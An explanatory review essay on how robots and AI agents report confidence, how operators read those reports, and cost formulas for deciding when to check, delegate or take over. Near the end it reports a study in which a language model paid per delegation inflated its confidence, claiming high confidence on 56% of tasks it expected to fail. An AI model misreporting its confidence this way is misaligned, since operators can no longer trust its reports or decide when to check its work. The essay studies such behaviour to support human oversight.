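As with the grid-world robot, average trust is a poor test, because a good signal should raise trust in the right labels and lower it in the wrong ones. People accepted 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones on the blurred photographs, where they most needed help. Ingram and colleagues found no sign that any of the displays widened that gap.

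Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, attribute the problem to the classifier's confidence figures. These were class probabilities, which can be high even when the label is wrong. They trained a separate neural network to predict whether each of the classifier's labels was correct, using features the classifier had extracted from the image. The training target was 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one.

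They tested it on 16 engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, in two rounds of eight. Each person worked through 50 images with a classifier that used the new network and 50 with one that used class probabilities. Both were right 80% of the time. Before each label, the classifier displayed a message that it did or did not need assistance, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the image herself. In the first round, the average results were:

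| Per 50 images | Class probability | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers when the classifier was right (of 40) | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Classifier errors left uncorrected (of 10) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust was 34% higher with the separate network. It was 52% higher in the second round, where the system also used a prediction of the participant's trust to decide when to ask for help.

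These results conflict less with the earlier experiment than they seem to. Ingram's team compared a confidence display with none, while Warmsley and colleagues compared a good signal with a poor one and did not test people without a signal. They showed that people work better with the good signal, but the poor one may have been worse than none. The percentage also appeared only after participants had decided whether to help, so the requests for assistance must have guided that decision.

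The starting threshold may also have put the baseline at an unfair disadvantage. In the first round, both classifiers initially asked for help when their confidence was below 50%, and the system then adjusted this threshold in five-point steps based on what the participant did. Overconfident classifiers rarely report confidence below 50%, so a higher starting threshold might have closed part of the gap without a new network. It probably wouldn't have closed all of it, because the class probabilities for right and wrong labels overlapped heavily. The sample was also tiny, and all the participants had experience with AI and worked for the same company as the researchers, who have a patent pending on the system.

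In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich also use a second model, which corrects a robot's initial assessment of itself using four features. On a simulated navigation task and a task with a robot arm, it calibrated the reports as well as Platt scaling did. Unlike Platt scaling, it also separated successes from failures very well when the initial assessment separated them much less well.

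### More use, but not necessarily better use

The clearest evidence that non-experts respond to confidence information comes from *The Effect of Displaying System Confidence Information* (Verame, Costanza and Ramchurn, 2016), a laboratory study for the British research project ORCHID. Its 60 participants chose between correcting the grammar in a text by hand and checking a manuscript that a software agent had transcribed, where a mistake might be a single wrong letter. They could also accept the agent's work without checking it. Half of them saw the agent's confidence in each transcription, on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

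Payment varied as well. Some people got a flat £6. Others got 50p for each agent task they submitted without mistakes and 20p for each correct grammar task, or the reverse. The table shows how many agent tasks each group of ten completed:

| Payment | Without confidence information | With confidence information |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 50 | 94 |
| More for agent tasks | 184 | 194 |
| More for grammar tasks | 28 | 66 |

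People who saw the agent's confidence used the agent for a significantly larger share of their work, but nearly all the increase came from the groups that had no financial reason to prefer the agent. In the last row, people did more of the tasks that paid 20p, although a grammar task paid 50p and usually took less time. They may have lost little money by doing so, since earnings were capped at £10 and people on this payment scheme averaged £9.52. The pattern across the rows could also be chance, because the statistical test found no interaction between payment and confidence information.

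Confidence information made no significant difference to earnings, speed or the share of tasks that people got right. Verame and colleagues note that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. The earnings result is also weak evidence of no effect, because the £10 limit left many people almost no room to improve.

People who saw the agent's confidence also accepted more of its work unchecked, but on average 85% of the transcriptions they accepted this way had high or very high confidence. Across the whole experiment, 79% of unchecked transcriptions were correct, compared with 82% of those people had reviewed. Skipping the check seems to have had little effect on accuracy, although the 79% includes some transcriptions people accepted without seeing any confidence information.

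Some people will disregard even a good confidence signal. In interviews, 13 of the 30 people who saw the agent's confidence gave reasons for disregarding it, often that they didn't trust software they considered similar. People who weren't shown its confidence had to judge the agent by comparing it with such software, for example spelling checkers.

### Confidence in what?

A report of 90% is easy to misread if it doesn't specify which event is 90% likely. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) use the example of a robot that fills bins with bolts and screws for a person who builds gearboxes. They define the robot's proficiency by how likely it is to reach the goal, and how fully, within what time, under what variations in its surroundings, and by what standard.

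Suppose the robot has a 98% chance of picking up each part, and a bin needs 12 parts. Its chance of filling one bin without a failed pick is about 78%, and its chance of filling ten in a row is about 9%. All three figures are accurate, but a person who has promised ten gearboxes by lunchtime needs the last one. If she hears "98%" and assumes it refers to the morning's work, she will greatly overestimate the chance of success, even though the robot is perfectly calibrated.

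The standard for success matters as much as the event being predicted. The robot may count a bin as full even if one screw is the wrong length, which could make the bin useless to her. The robot could report a 78% chance of filling the next bin with the right parts within five minutes, provided that nobody moves the tray. This covers everything in the definition but takes much longer to read than "78%". When the task is obvious, the details may not be worth the time. Participants in the ORCHID study could see which transcription each confidence level referred to, and a label such as "very high" was enough to influence them.

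Neither that study nor Ingram's compared reports that named their standard with reports that didn't. The case for naming the standard therefore rests on reasoning like the gearbox example. That case is strongest for long tasks, where success can mean several things.

### Numbers, words and colours

The display that people like best isn't always the quickest to read. Half of Ingram's participants preferred the bar graph, but participants took 19.2 seconds per photograph with it, compared with 18.2 with percentages, 17.1 with colours and 16.4 without confidence information. They didn't rate the bar graph as more work, but over 500 photographs it would add about 23 minutes compared with showing no confidence information, with no evidence of better decisions.

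Colours and labels are quick to read because they leave out detail, and whether that matters depends on the decision. Suppose "high" covers everything from 60% to 80%. An operator who needs at least 50% confidence to send the robot can act on the label alone, but one who needs at least 75% can't tell whether to send it. Designers can avoid this problem by placing the boundaries between labels where people's decisions change, but people with different stakes will need different boundaries.

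Words have the further disadvantage that readers may not take them in the sense the developer intended. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. *Relying on the Unreliable* includes these results:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
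| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Readers treated "I'm not 100% sure" almost as an admission of ignorance, though the word "maybe" probably contributed. The phrase is literally true even of an answer with a 99% chance of being right. A system that adds such a phrase to every answer as a precaution will lead people to ignore many good answers.

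The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests that each phrase received about 25 judgements. That would give a standard error of about 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be due to chance.

Expressing doubt in the first person may also make a signal more useful. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person uncertainty, as in the title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that first-person doubt reduces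 misuse, but weaker evidence that it works better than impersonal wording, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be significant.

Readers tend to trust a language model too much when it expresses no uncertainty. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' estimates of how likely those answers were to be right. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the internal confidence did. Rewording the explanations to match the internal confidence narrowed both gaps. The finding about readers doesn't depend on the quality of the models, which date from before 2025.

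To choose words that match a system's confidence, a developer needs to know how people interpret those words. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a language model wrote versions of the same answer at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to declining to reply, and people then rated how confident each one sounded. A developer could use ratings like these to find a phrase that readers take to mean about 70%, instead of guessing that "likely" conveys it.

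Numbers avoid this translation, and past results can show directly whether they are accurate. But people may misread numbers too. In the dot-counting experiment by Li and Steyvers, the average new user read a stated 10% as 29%. Showing a word beside its number, as in "likely (70%)", would let a hurried reader use the word and a careful reader use the number.

### While she can still choose

A warning has to be short enough as well as early enough. Norton and colleagues divide the time a message takes into the time the robot needs to put its assessment into a form it can communicate, the time to transmit it, and the time the person needs to perceive and understand it. They also measure *forecasting time*, the interval between the prediction of a failure and the failure itself. The message is useful only if the forecasting time is longer than the sum of these three times and the time the person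 needs to act.

Suppose the gearbox robot predicts that it will drop a bin in eight seconds. It needs one second to compose a warning and five to speak a full sentence, and the operator needs one more to understand it. That leaves her one second to catch the bin. If the robot says only "Bin slipping", which takes one second, she has five seconds to catch it, and the robot can say the full sentence once the bin is safe.

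Showing confidence early can also help people choose their work. In the ORCHID study, confidence appeared in the list of available tasks, so participants could decide which transcriptions to check before opening any of them. The display for HRL's classifier showed the percentage after the decision, so it could help people judge the classifier but not the current label.

The main objection to an early figure is that it can replace the person's own judgement. In the grid world, people followed even random reports. If she knows something the robot doesn't, it may be better for her to make her own estimate before seeing the robot's. This takes longer, so it suits choosing between two repair plans much better than responding to a slipping bin.

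### Reasons and next steps

An operator who sees a low figure knows to expect trouble but not how to fix it. In one of Norton's examples, the gearbox robot reports that it will probably drop a bin, and the person has to ask why before she can help. The most useful thing for her to learn is whether she can change the outcome. The robot might report 5% either because its gripper can't open wide enough for the bin or because a table is blocking its arm. In the first case she should give the job to somebody else, and in the second she can move the table.

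A confidence report that gives an incomplete reason can waste the operator's effort. Norton and colleagues describe a robot that reports a low chance of picking up a large screw. The operator understands that the robot will probably fail, but not why, so she stands the screw upright to make it easier to grasp. This doesn't help because the screw is too big for the gripper. If the report had included the cause, she would have fetched the screw herself.

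But explanations can also persuade people without informing them. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident in a language model's answers, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A reason is safest when the operator can check it, for example by looking to see whether a table is in the robot's way. She can't check a paragraph about the robot's planning method, but its fluency may still impress her.

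Sometimes a signal only needs to tell the person what to do next. The classifier in Warmsley's experiment asked for assistance without giving a reason, and participants had little use for one because they could see the image and had only five seconds to decide. A person deciding whether to repair a robot, move an obstacle or abandon a search would need more than a request for assistance.

### Is a calibrated number best for the team?

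People may make better decisions if a robot with a 70% chance of success reports a higher figure. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou used thousands of human decisions to model how people revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. They then altered the displayed confidence to make people's final answers as good as possible. In four tasks with images, text and tables of data, people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it was, even if its original figures were well calibrated.

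For example, suppose a robot has a 70% chance of completing a task, but its operator thinks the chance is 50% and moves only halfway towards any figure the robot reports. If it accurately reports 70%, she ends up at 60%. If it reports 90%, she ends up at the correct 70%. If the task is worth delegating only when the chance is at least 65%, she should delegate it, but she will do so only after the inflated report.

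Inflating the figure corrects for this operator's habit but misleads everybody who doesn't share it. Someone who takes the 90% at face value will send the robot on a task that requires an 80% chance of success, when its real chance is 70%. Sometimes the figure should be lowered instead. For the average new user in Li and Steyvers's model, the display would have to show about 30% to convey a true chance of 50%, and 91% to convey 90%.

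Habits also change with experience. An operator who sees the outcomes of tasks rated 90% will gradually notice that only 70% succeed. She may then distrust the reports more than she did at first, as people did in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. Vodrahalli's team found gains in the answers people gave just after seeing the advice, and its measure of success included people's confidence in those answers. These results support adjusting the display for a user who will see it once or rarely learns the outcome, but they are much weaker evidence for adjusting it for an operator who works with the same robot every day.

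Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, raise a different problem. Even a reader who uses calibrated figures rationally can find them hard to combine with what she knows herself. Suppose a robot can detect whether a floor is smooth but not whether it is wet. It reports 70% for smooth floors and 40% for rough ones. The operator can see the water, and she knows that it makes the robot less likely to succeed. The table shows how many attempts succeed:

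| Floor | Dry | Wet | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (robot reports 70%) | 33 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 35 of 50 |
| Rough (robot reports 40%) | 6 of 10 | 14 of 40 | 20 of 50 |

The reports are exactly calibrated overall. But when the floor is wet, the robot succeeds in 20% of the attempts it rates at 70% and 35% of those it rates at 40%, because smooth floors become slippery. An operator who has to choose between two wet rooms, and naturally picks the one with the higher rating, will pick the worse one.

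Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that confidence figures should be *aligned* with the person's own confidence, so that a higher figure never means a lower chance of success once her view is taken into account. They prove that this holds if the figures are calibrated separately at each level of her confidence. In the example, the robot could ask whether the floor is wet and then report 20% for a wet smooth floor and 35% for a wet rough one. In their later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), about 700 people played a card game with an AI's help. People did better when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own, and recalibrating the AI's confidence in this way improved both the alignment and the results.

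The two proposals solve different problems. Vodrahalli's adjustment compensates for how people read a number. It can't fix the wet-floor reports, because raising or stretching the figures still ranks smooth floors above rough ones. Alignment adds information the robot lacked, and the resulting figures remain calibrated, so an engineer can still check them against outcomes. But the system must learn what the operator thinks before it reports, and it needs enough past results at each level of her confidence. A robot with 100 recorded attempts and five levels would have only about 20 for each, before splitting them further by the confidence it reported.

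For repeated work, I think a calibrated figure is the better starting point. If people misread it, designers can change the wording or add practice with feedback. Inflating the number hides the misreading and makes the system's record look worse.

### How to test a signal

A confidence signal needs more than one test because it can fail at several points. Norton and colleagues organise their metrics around a cycle in which the robot assesses itself, communicates the result, the person interprets it, and the robot observes how she responds. These stages help a designer locate a fault. If an operator sends a robot into the wrong building, the robot's confidence figure may have been wrong, or she may have misheard it, or understood it and still chosen badly.

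Testers can check the robot's figures before anyone else sees them. They can calculate AUROC and calibration error, as Cao and colleagues did, or use a curve described by Norton and colleagues, which plots the success rate on accepted tasks against the share of tasks the robot rejects. If robots A and B each reject the five buildings they gave the lowest figure, robot A's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, and robot B's rises to 100%. A non-expert can read this curve easily because it shows how much better the results will be if people take over the tasks the robot is least sure about.

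Tests with people can then follow three levels of understanding:

- **Perception.** The operator repeats the message, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. Errors here point to noise, poor visibility or a message that is too long.
- **Comprehension.** She explains what the figure refers to, and the tester counts the questions she has to ask. If she thinks that 98% means the whole bin, the wording has failed even though she heard it perfectly.
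- **Projection.** The tester pauses the task and asks what the robot will do next, or whether it will succeed. Her answer can then be compared with what happens.

At the last level, Norton and colleagues distinguish how easily a person can predict the outcome from how accurate her prediction is. A polished display may make her very sure of a wrong prediction, so it isn't enough to ask whether the signal was clear. Checking that she agrees with the robot isn't enough either, because both may be wrong.

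Asking people questions interrupts their work and may make them pay more attention than usual. Testers can also watch what people do after a report, such as changing the robot's instructions or moving an obstacle, and should record whether each change helped. If an operator responds to a warning by standing an oversized screw upright, that shows the operator noticed the warning, but not that the warning was useful.

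A test of a confidence signal should include two comparison groups. One should work without the signal, to show whether it is worth displaying at all, which Warmsley's experiment couldn't establish. The other should see the same confidence figures shuffled among the tasks, to show how much of the benefit comes only from a reminder to pay attention, which the grid-world study left open. Every group should be scored on completed tasks, harmful failures and time spent, since people can use a system more, or like its display better, without doing better work.

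Norton and colleagues describe their metrics as a starting point and acknowledge that researchers haven't yet thoroughly validated some of them. They list dozens of measures, which is too many for one experiment, and the measures can conflict. For example, a fuller message may be easier to understand but too slow to act on. The designer therefore has to decide before the test which measure matters most. The designer also has to test the signal on the people who will use it, because engineers who already know what a class probability is may understand a display that confuses a new operator.

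## When should an operator act on the report, and when check the work?

An operator who understands a confidence figure perfectly still has to decide what to do about it. She can work that out if she measures the harm from a failure and the effort of preventing one in the same unit, such as minutes of her time.

### Accepting a finished result

An AI agent has finished a task. Checking its work takes the operator 10 minutes and catches every failure. A failure she misses costs her 60 minutes more than one she catches straight away. If p is the chance that the work is correct, accepting it unchecked costs her 60 × (1 − p) minutes on average, while checking costs 10 whatever p is. She should therefore accept it unchecked only if:

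p > 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a missed failure)

Here the threshold is 1 − 10/60, or about 83%. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for an agent that must either act alone or refer a decision to a person, and prove that it minimizes average cost when the agent's estimates are calibrated.

The p in this rule is the true chance of success, which can be far from the stated one. Suppose an agent states 85% for every task but succeeds at only 35%. An operator who believed the 85% would skip the check, because the expected loss would be 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes, just under the 10 that checking takes. The true expected loss from skipping it is 0.65 × 60 = 39 minutes.

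The threshold also depends on what is at stake, even within one document. If a check takes 10 minutes and a wrong invoice total would waste 600, the operator should check the total unless the chance that it is right exceeds 98%. If a wrong memo line would waste only 5 minutes, the same check is never worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues for this reason against using one confidence threshold for every field. It also accounts for errors that remain after review. If 5% of reviewed fields are still wrong, a threshold of 83% falls to 78%.

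That formula treats the remaining errors as a fixed share of all results. A check may instead miss a fixed share, m, of the failures, in which case the threshold is:

1 − (cost of a check / ((1 − m) × cost of a missed failure))

If the check misses half the failures, the threshold is 67%, and if it misses five in six or more, checking is never worthwhile. A worse check therefore justifies less checking, but only when the alternative is to accept the result. When both the agent and the check are poor, the operator should look for a better check or get the work done another way.

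People can miss errors when they check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, in which participants overlooked small but important errors in the record of the agent's steps. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. A team that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the display had improved the check.

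The person checking may also bear only part of the loss from a mistake. If a missed failure loses her employer 60 minutes but she bears only 12 of them, her own threshold is 1 − 10/12, or 17%, so she will skip most of the checks her employer would want. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show with a more general model that a worker can lower the value of her output in this way without being careless or misjudging the AI. A slight difference in checking ability can also lead one worker to check and another to stop entirely. The remedy is to make checking easier for her or to make failures matter more to her. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

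The same work points out that review capacity doesn't grow when agents produce more. An operator who gets 20 results a day and has an hour for checking can check only six, even if all 20 fall below the threshold. She should check the six with the highest expected loss, meaning the chance of failure times the loss it would cause. To pick them, she needs reports that distinguish good work from bad.

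### Deciding whether to delegate

Before the task, the operator can also do the work herself. Say this takes her 40 minutes and always succeeds, while giving the agent its instructions takes 5. If she delegates, checks the result and redoes the task whenever the agent fails, her average cost is 5 + 10 + 40 × (1 − p). This is less than 40 when:

p > (time to instruct + time to check) / time to do it by hand

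The threshold is 15/40, or 37.5%. If she doesn't check, a failure costs her 60 minutes plus the 40 she eventually spends redoing the work. The table shows her average cost in minutes, with the cheapest option in bold:

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Do it by hand | Delegate and check | Delegate, don't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | **40** | 43 | 75 |
| 60% | 40 | **31** | 45 |
| 90% | 40 | 19 | **15** |

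An agent can therefore be worth using long before its work is good enough to accept unchecked. For the same reason, a modest error in a before-task report often does no harm. If the agent reports a 75% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, the operator would delegate the task and check the work in either case.

When checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, delegating with a check no longer saves time. If the check in this example took 35 minutes, instructing and checking together would take the full 40, so delegating would break even only if the agent never failed. *The Checking Problem* (2026) makes the same distinction for regulated firms. When checking costs much less than producing, as when software extracts fields from documents, a tool pays for itself even if people review everything, but it doesn't when the work is mainly judgement.

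The choice is then between doing the task by hand and delegating it unchecked, which are the only options the user has in *The Confidence Game*. She should delegate when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r, where e is the effort of doing the task herself, c is the price of delegating it, and r is the value lost if the system fails. With the figures above, the threshold is 1 − (40 − 5)/100, or 65%.

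### The operator's own skill

Most operators sometimes make mistakes when they work by hand. If this one makes a mistake 20% of the time, and each mistake adds 60 minutes, doing the work by hand takes an average of 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 minutes. The threshold for delegating with a check then falls from 37.5% to 15/52, or 29%. If she believes she never makes mistakes, she will do some tasks by hand that she should delegate.

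People seem to weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments in which operators managed a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set its controllers to automatic or manual. Operators' trust in the automation corresponded to how they divided the work between automatic and manual control only when combined with their confidence in their own manual control. A model that used both, along with each person's bias, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. It also described operators' choices in a third experiment, with different faults.

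Part of that close fit may come from habit, because the model follows each operator over time and people tend to stay in whichever mode they are already using. The individual biases are also a concern for anyone designing a confidence display, because two operators with the same trust and self-confidence could still use the plant's controllers differently. These biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

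Even a good comparison doesn't determine what an operator does. Lee and See note in *Trust in automation* that she may trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In the delegation rule, this time and effort are part of the time to instruct, which designers can often reduce more easily than they can raise the chance of success.

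An operator's estimate of her own skill can also become outdated. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, distinguish systems that people can observe at any time from those that reveal their ability only in use. An air traffic controller can watch how well the radar works even while ignoring it, but nobody learns how well a photocopier sorts pages without using the sorter. Similarly, an operator learns how well she performs a task manually only by doing it. In their model, an operator's belief about a system's ability or her own drifts back towards its initial level when she gets no new information. An operator who has delegated everything for a year may therefore be comparing the agent's latest report with an outdated estimate of her own skill.

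### Stepping in during the task

A low in-task report isn't enough reason to take over, because the operator may do no better. Let p be the system's chance of finishing if she leaves it alone, and h the chance of finishing if she takes over. Stepping in pays when:

p < h − (cost of stepping in / cost of a failure)

Suppose a robot's reported chance of success falls to 40%, a failure would lose 60 minutes, and taking over would use 15 minutes of the operator's attention. If she would succeed 80% of the time, the threshold is 80% − 15/60 = 55%, so she should take over. If smoke in the corridor reduces her chance to 60%, the threshold is 35% and she should let the robot continue. Both chances must refer to the rest of the task, and the time the robot has already used doesn't count.

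A person or an automated system also has to notice when the task is going wrong. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an expected-value test for choosing between them. The test requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the losses from right and wrong decisions, and how common failures are. In an invented example, a person misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal periods, while automation misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 10%. A miss loses 60 minutes and a false alarm loses 5. If failures occur in 1% of periods, the person is the better choice, with an average loss of 0.17 minutes per period against 0.53 for automation. If they occur in 10%, automation is better, at 0.75 minutes against 1.25.

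When an agent's in-task reports are uninformative, the operator can check at planned points instead. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that spaces these checks to minimize the expected total time. They based it on how eight people dealt with agents' errors. These people confirmed the result, found the faulty step, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. In a test with 48 people, the planned checks cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them.

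If an agent performs 20 one-minute steps with a 3% chance of an error at each, the chance of an error in the first ten steps is about 26%. When there is an error, a check halfway through saves the ten minutes of work that would have been built on it. The check therefore saves about 2.6 minutes on average, and is worth doing if it takes less time than that. The operator needs only a rough error rate to plan such checks, whatever the agent reports.

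### Correcting reports from a record

An operator may still be able to use an agent's inaccurate confidence figures once she knows how earlier ones turned out. For each task, she records the type of task, the figure she had when she made her decision, and whether the result was correct. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that users must generally estimate how informative an AI's reports are from cases where they have both the report and a human-verified outcome, such as cases from a pilot.

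Imagine another agent with a 35% success rate, which states 95% for some tasks and 85% for the rest. The operator's record of 100 tasks shows:

| Stated confidence | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| 85% | 70 | 7 | 10% |

Both figures are above the 83% threshold, so an operator who believed them would accept everything and lose 65 × 60 = 3,900 minutes. Checking everything would take 1,000 minutes. If she accepts the first group unchecked and checks the second, the total is 2 × 60 + 70 × 10 = 820 minutes. Using the corrected reports this way takes 18% less time than checking everything, even though the agent is badly overconfident.

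A small group can make the correction misleading. If the agent has stated 95% only five times and succeeded each time, the record shows 100%, but an agent that usually fails hasn't yet earned an unchecked 95%. The operator can blend the group's results with the base rate:

estimate = (successes in the group + k × base rate) / (tasks in the group + k)

Here k is the number of tasks the base rate counts as in the estimate. With no results, the estimate is the base rate. With k = 5, five successes out of five give an estimate of 67.5%, so she should keep checking, while 28 out of 30 give 85%, so she can stop checking. Choosing k is a judgement, but it should be smaller if the agent's past reports on similar tasks have distinguished good work from bad.

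The operator should also use the base rate instead of the reports when the reports don't distinguish successes from failures. If tasks reported at 95% and 85% confidence had both succeeded 35% of the time, she would correct both reports to 35% and check everything. If the agent succeeded at 90% of its tasks whatever confidence it reported, she would accept everything.

Keeping the record takes little extra time for results that the operator checks anyway. But she must also check some of the results she would otherwise accept, so that she notices if the agent gets worse. In the example, each extra check of a 95% result takes her 6 minutes more than accepting it. Checking one in ten, picked at random, would add about 0.6 minutes per result. If she checked only the results that looked suspicious, the record would make the agent seem worse than it is.

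Excessive caution also leaves gaps in the record. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that users who delegate less learn less about how well the agent does the tasks they keep. An operator can let the agent attempt some of those tasks while she does them herself, then compare the results. In the delegation example, this would take 5 minutes to instruct the agent, plus the time to compare.

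A fixed correction relies on future errors resembling past ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies agents that decide when to escalate a task, advises developers to improve calibration before adjusting thresholds. It argues that no threshold on a miscalibrated signal can recover the cases where the agent was confidently wrong. That holds when failures get the same high figures as successes, but a threshold can correct for a steady bias. If every report is 10 points too high, raising the threshold from 83% to 93% corrects for it completely.

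### Asking for a second look

An operator can also have a separate AI reviewer look for faults. In the test by Kaddour and colleagues, this added 29 cents to the cost of each estimate, far less than the cost of 10 minutes of an engineer's time. But the reviewer is worth paying for only if its verdict could change what the operator does.

For example, a reviewer might flag 70% of failures and 20% of correct results. If the agent succeeds at 35% of its tasks, work that passes the review is correct only 59% of the time, so the operator still has to check everything and the review saves her no time. If the agent succeeds at 80% of its tasks, work that passes is correct 91% of the time. She can accept that work and check only the 30% of results that the reviewer flagged, which cuts her average time per result from 10 minutes to 6.6. Under this rule, a fallible reviewer saves more time with a good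 agent than with a bad one.

The calculation fails if the agent and the reviewer misunderstand the task in the same way, which is more likely when they run on the same model. The reviewer also has to put in the right amount of effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in 540 sessions, telling an AI reviewer how often the drafts contained errors. It counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered the whole draft, so a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contained errors (27 minutes out of 600). In almost every session, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near that threshold. That is close to the best policy, but the reviewer could rely on the error rate it was given. If an operator passes on an agent's inflated confidence instead, the reviewer may check nothing.

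Using a stronger model is sometimes cheaper than adding a reviewer. In a smaller comparison from the same work, a weaker model with a reviewer and a stronger model working alone both let no errors through, but the weaker model and its reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

### New kinds of task

All these corrections are weakest when the operator gives the agent a new kind of task, because the record has no matching tasks, the base rate comes from different work, and nobody has measured how many faults the reviewer misses on such tasks. Israelsen and colleagues warn that in new settings a system's models, goals, data and reasoning may fall short of its user's standards, or exceed them, in unexpected ways.

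DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how badly a confidence correction can transfer between tasks. They had eight language models make decisions such as whether a loan application would be approved or whether readers would find a comment toxic. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred decisions to a person. On average, GPT-5-mini's estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions to 27 points too high on one group of comments. A correction fitted to those loans would raise the model's confidence on those comments, where it was already too high.

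For the first few tasks of a new kind, the operator should therefore check every result, however confident the agent is. If she thinks success and failure are equally likely, accepting a result loses her 30 minutes on average, while checking it takes 10. The checks also start a record for that kind of task. A new kind of task can be hard to recognise. An invoice in a foreign currency may look like the previous hundred invoices, so she should record the task's general type and any features that might matter, such as the currency.

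### When reliance is reasonable

An operator can reasonably act on a report without checking the work if the agent has a record on similar tasks, people can verify the outcomes, nobody rewards the agent for sounding confident, and the harm from a mistake is reversible. The first two conditions make it possible to correct the agent's stated confidence, as described above. If nobody can tell whether an agent's strategy advice was good, even after a year, then a thousand past reports of 90% confidence don't show how far to trust the next one.

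An agent's rewards can change its reports after the operator has learned to read them. In *The Confidence Game*, the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates. Consistent honesty is not a stable outcome in this game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame each failure on bad luck, and the agent could bluff without penalty. The experimenters put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

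The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, which the model had to judge for itself. On questions where it stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time when asked directly and 74.0% of the time under the game's incentives. An operator with a threshold of 83% should therefore accept those answers unchecked in the first case and check them in the second, although the stated confidence was almost the same.

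Learning to discount such an agent's reports recovers only part of the loss. A user who took the reports at face value lost 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports, 71% of that loss would remain, because inflated reports no longer distinguish one task from another. These figures come from a model of the user and a language model that was told its incentives, so they don't measure how much commercial agents overstate their confidence. But an operator still has reason to ask whether a supplier earns more each time she delegates, and to start a new record if that changes.

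Reversibility matters because it limits the harm a missed failure can do. If the operator can restore the earlier version of a file in five minutes, a bad edit she notices the next day does little harm. If the agent has sent a payment or deleted the only copy of a file, the harm may have no clear limit. Designers can often make an agent's actions easier to reverse by holding payments for a day or having the agent work on a copy. This lowers the confidence the operator needs to act on a report without checking the work, even though the agent and its reports are no better.

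### Self-reports in high-stakes work

When a missed failure would waste a lot of time, the rule sets a threshold that is hard to meet. If a missed failure would lose 6,000 minutes and a check still takes 10, the operator should accept work unchecked only when its chance of success is above 99.83%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below one in 600, she would need about 1,800 comparable tasks without a failure. Few operators have such a record, and an update to the agent could make it obsolete.

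Some researchers nevertheless see a role for self-reports in serious work. *The Checking Problem* advises regulated firms to ask suppliers whether a system "know[s] when it is wrong", because the answer determines how much of its work people must review. The case for using self-reports is strongest where human checking is poor or scarce. If reviewers overlook small but important errors, requiring them to check everything may achieve less than sending them only the tenth of the work that the system marks as doubtful, with time to examine it properly.

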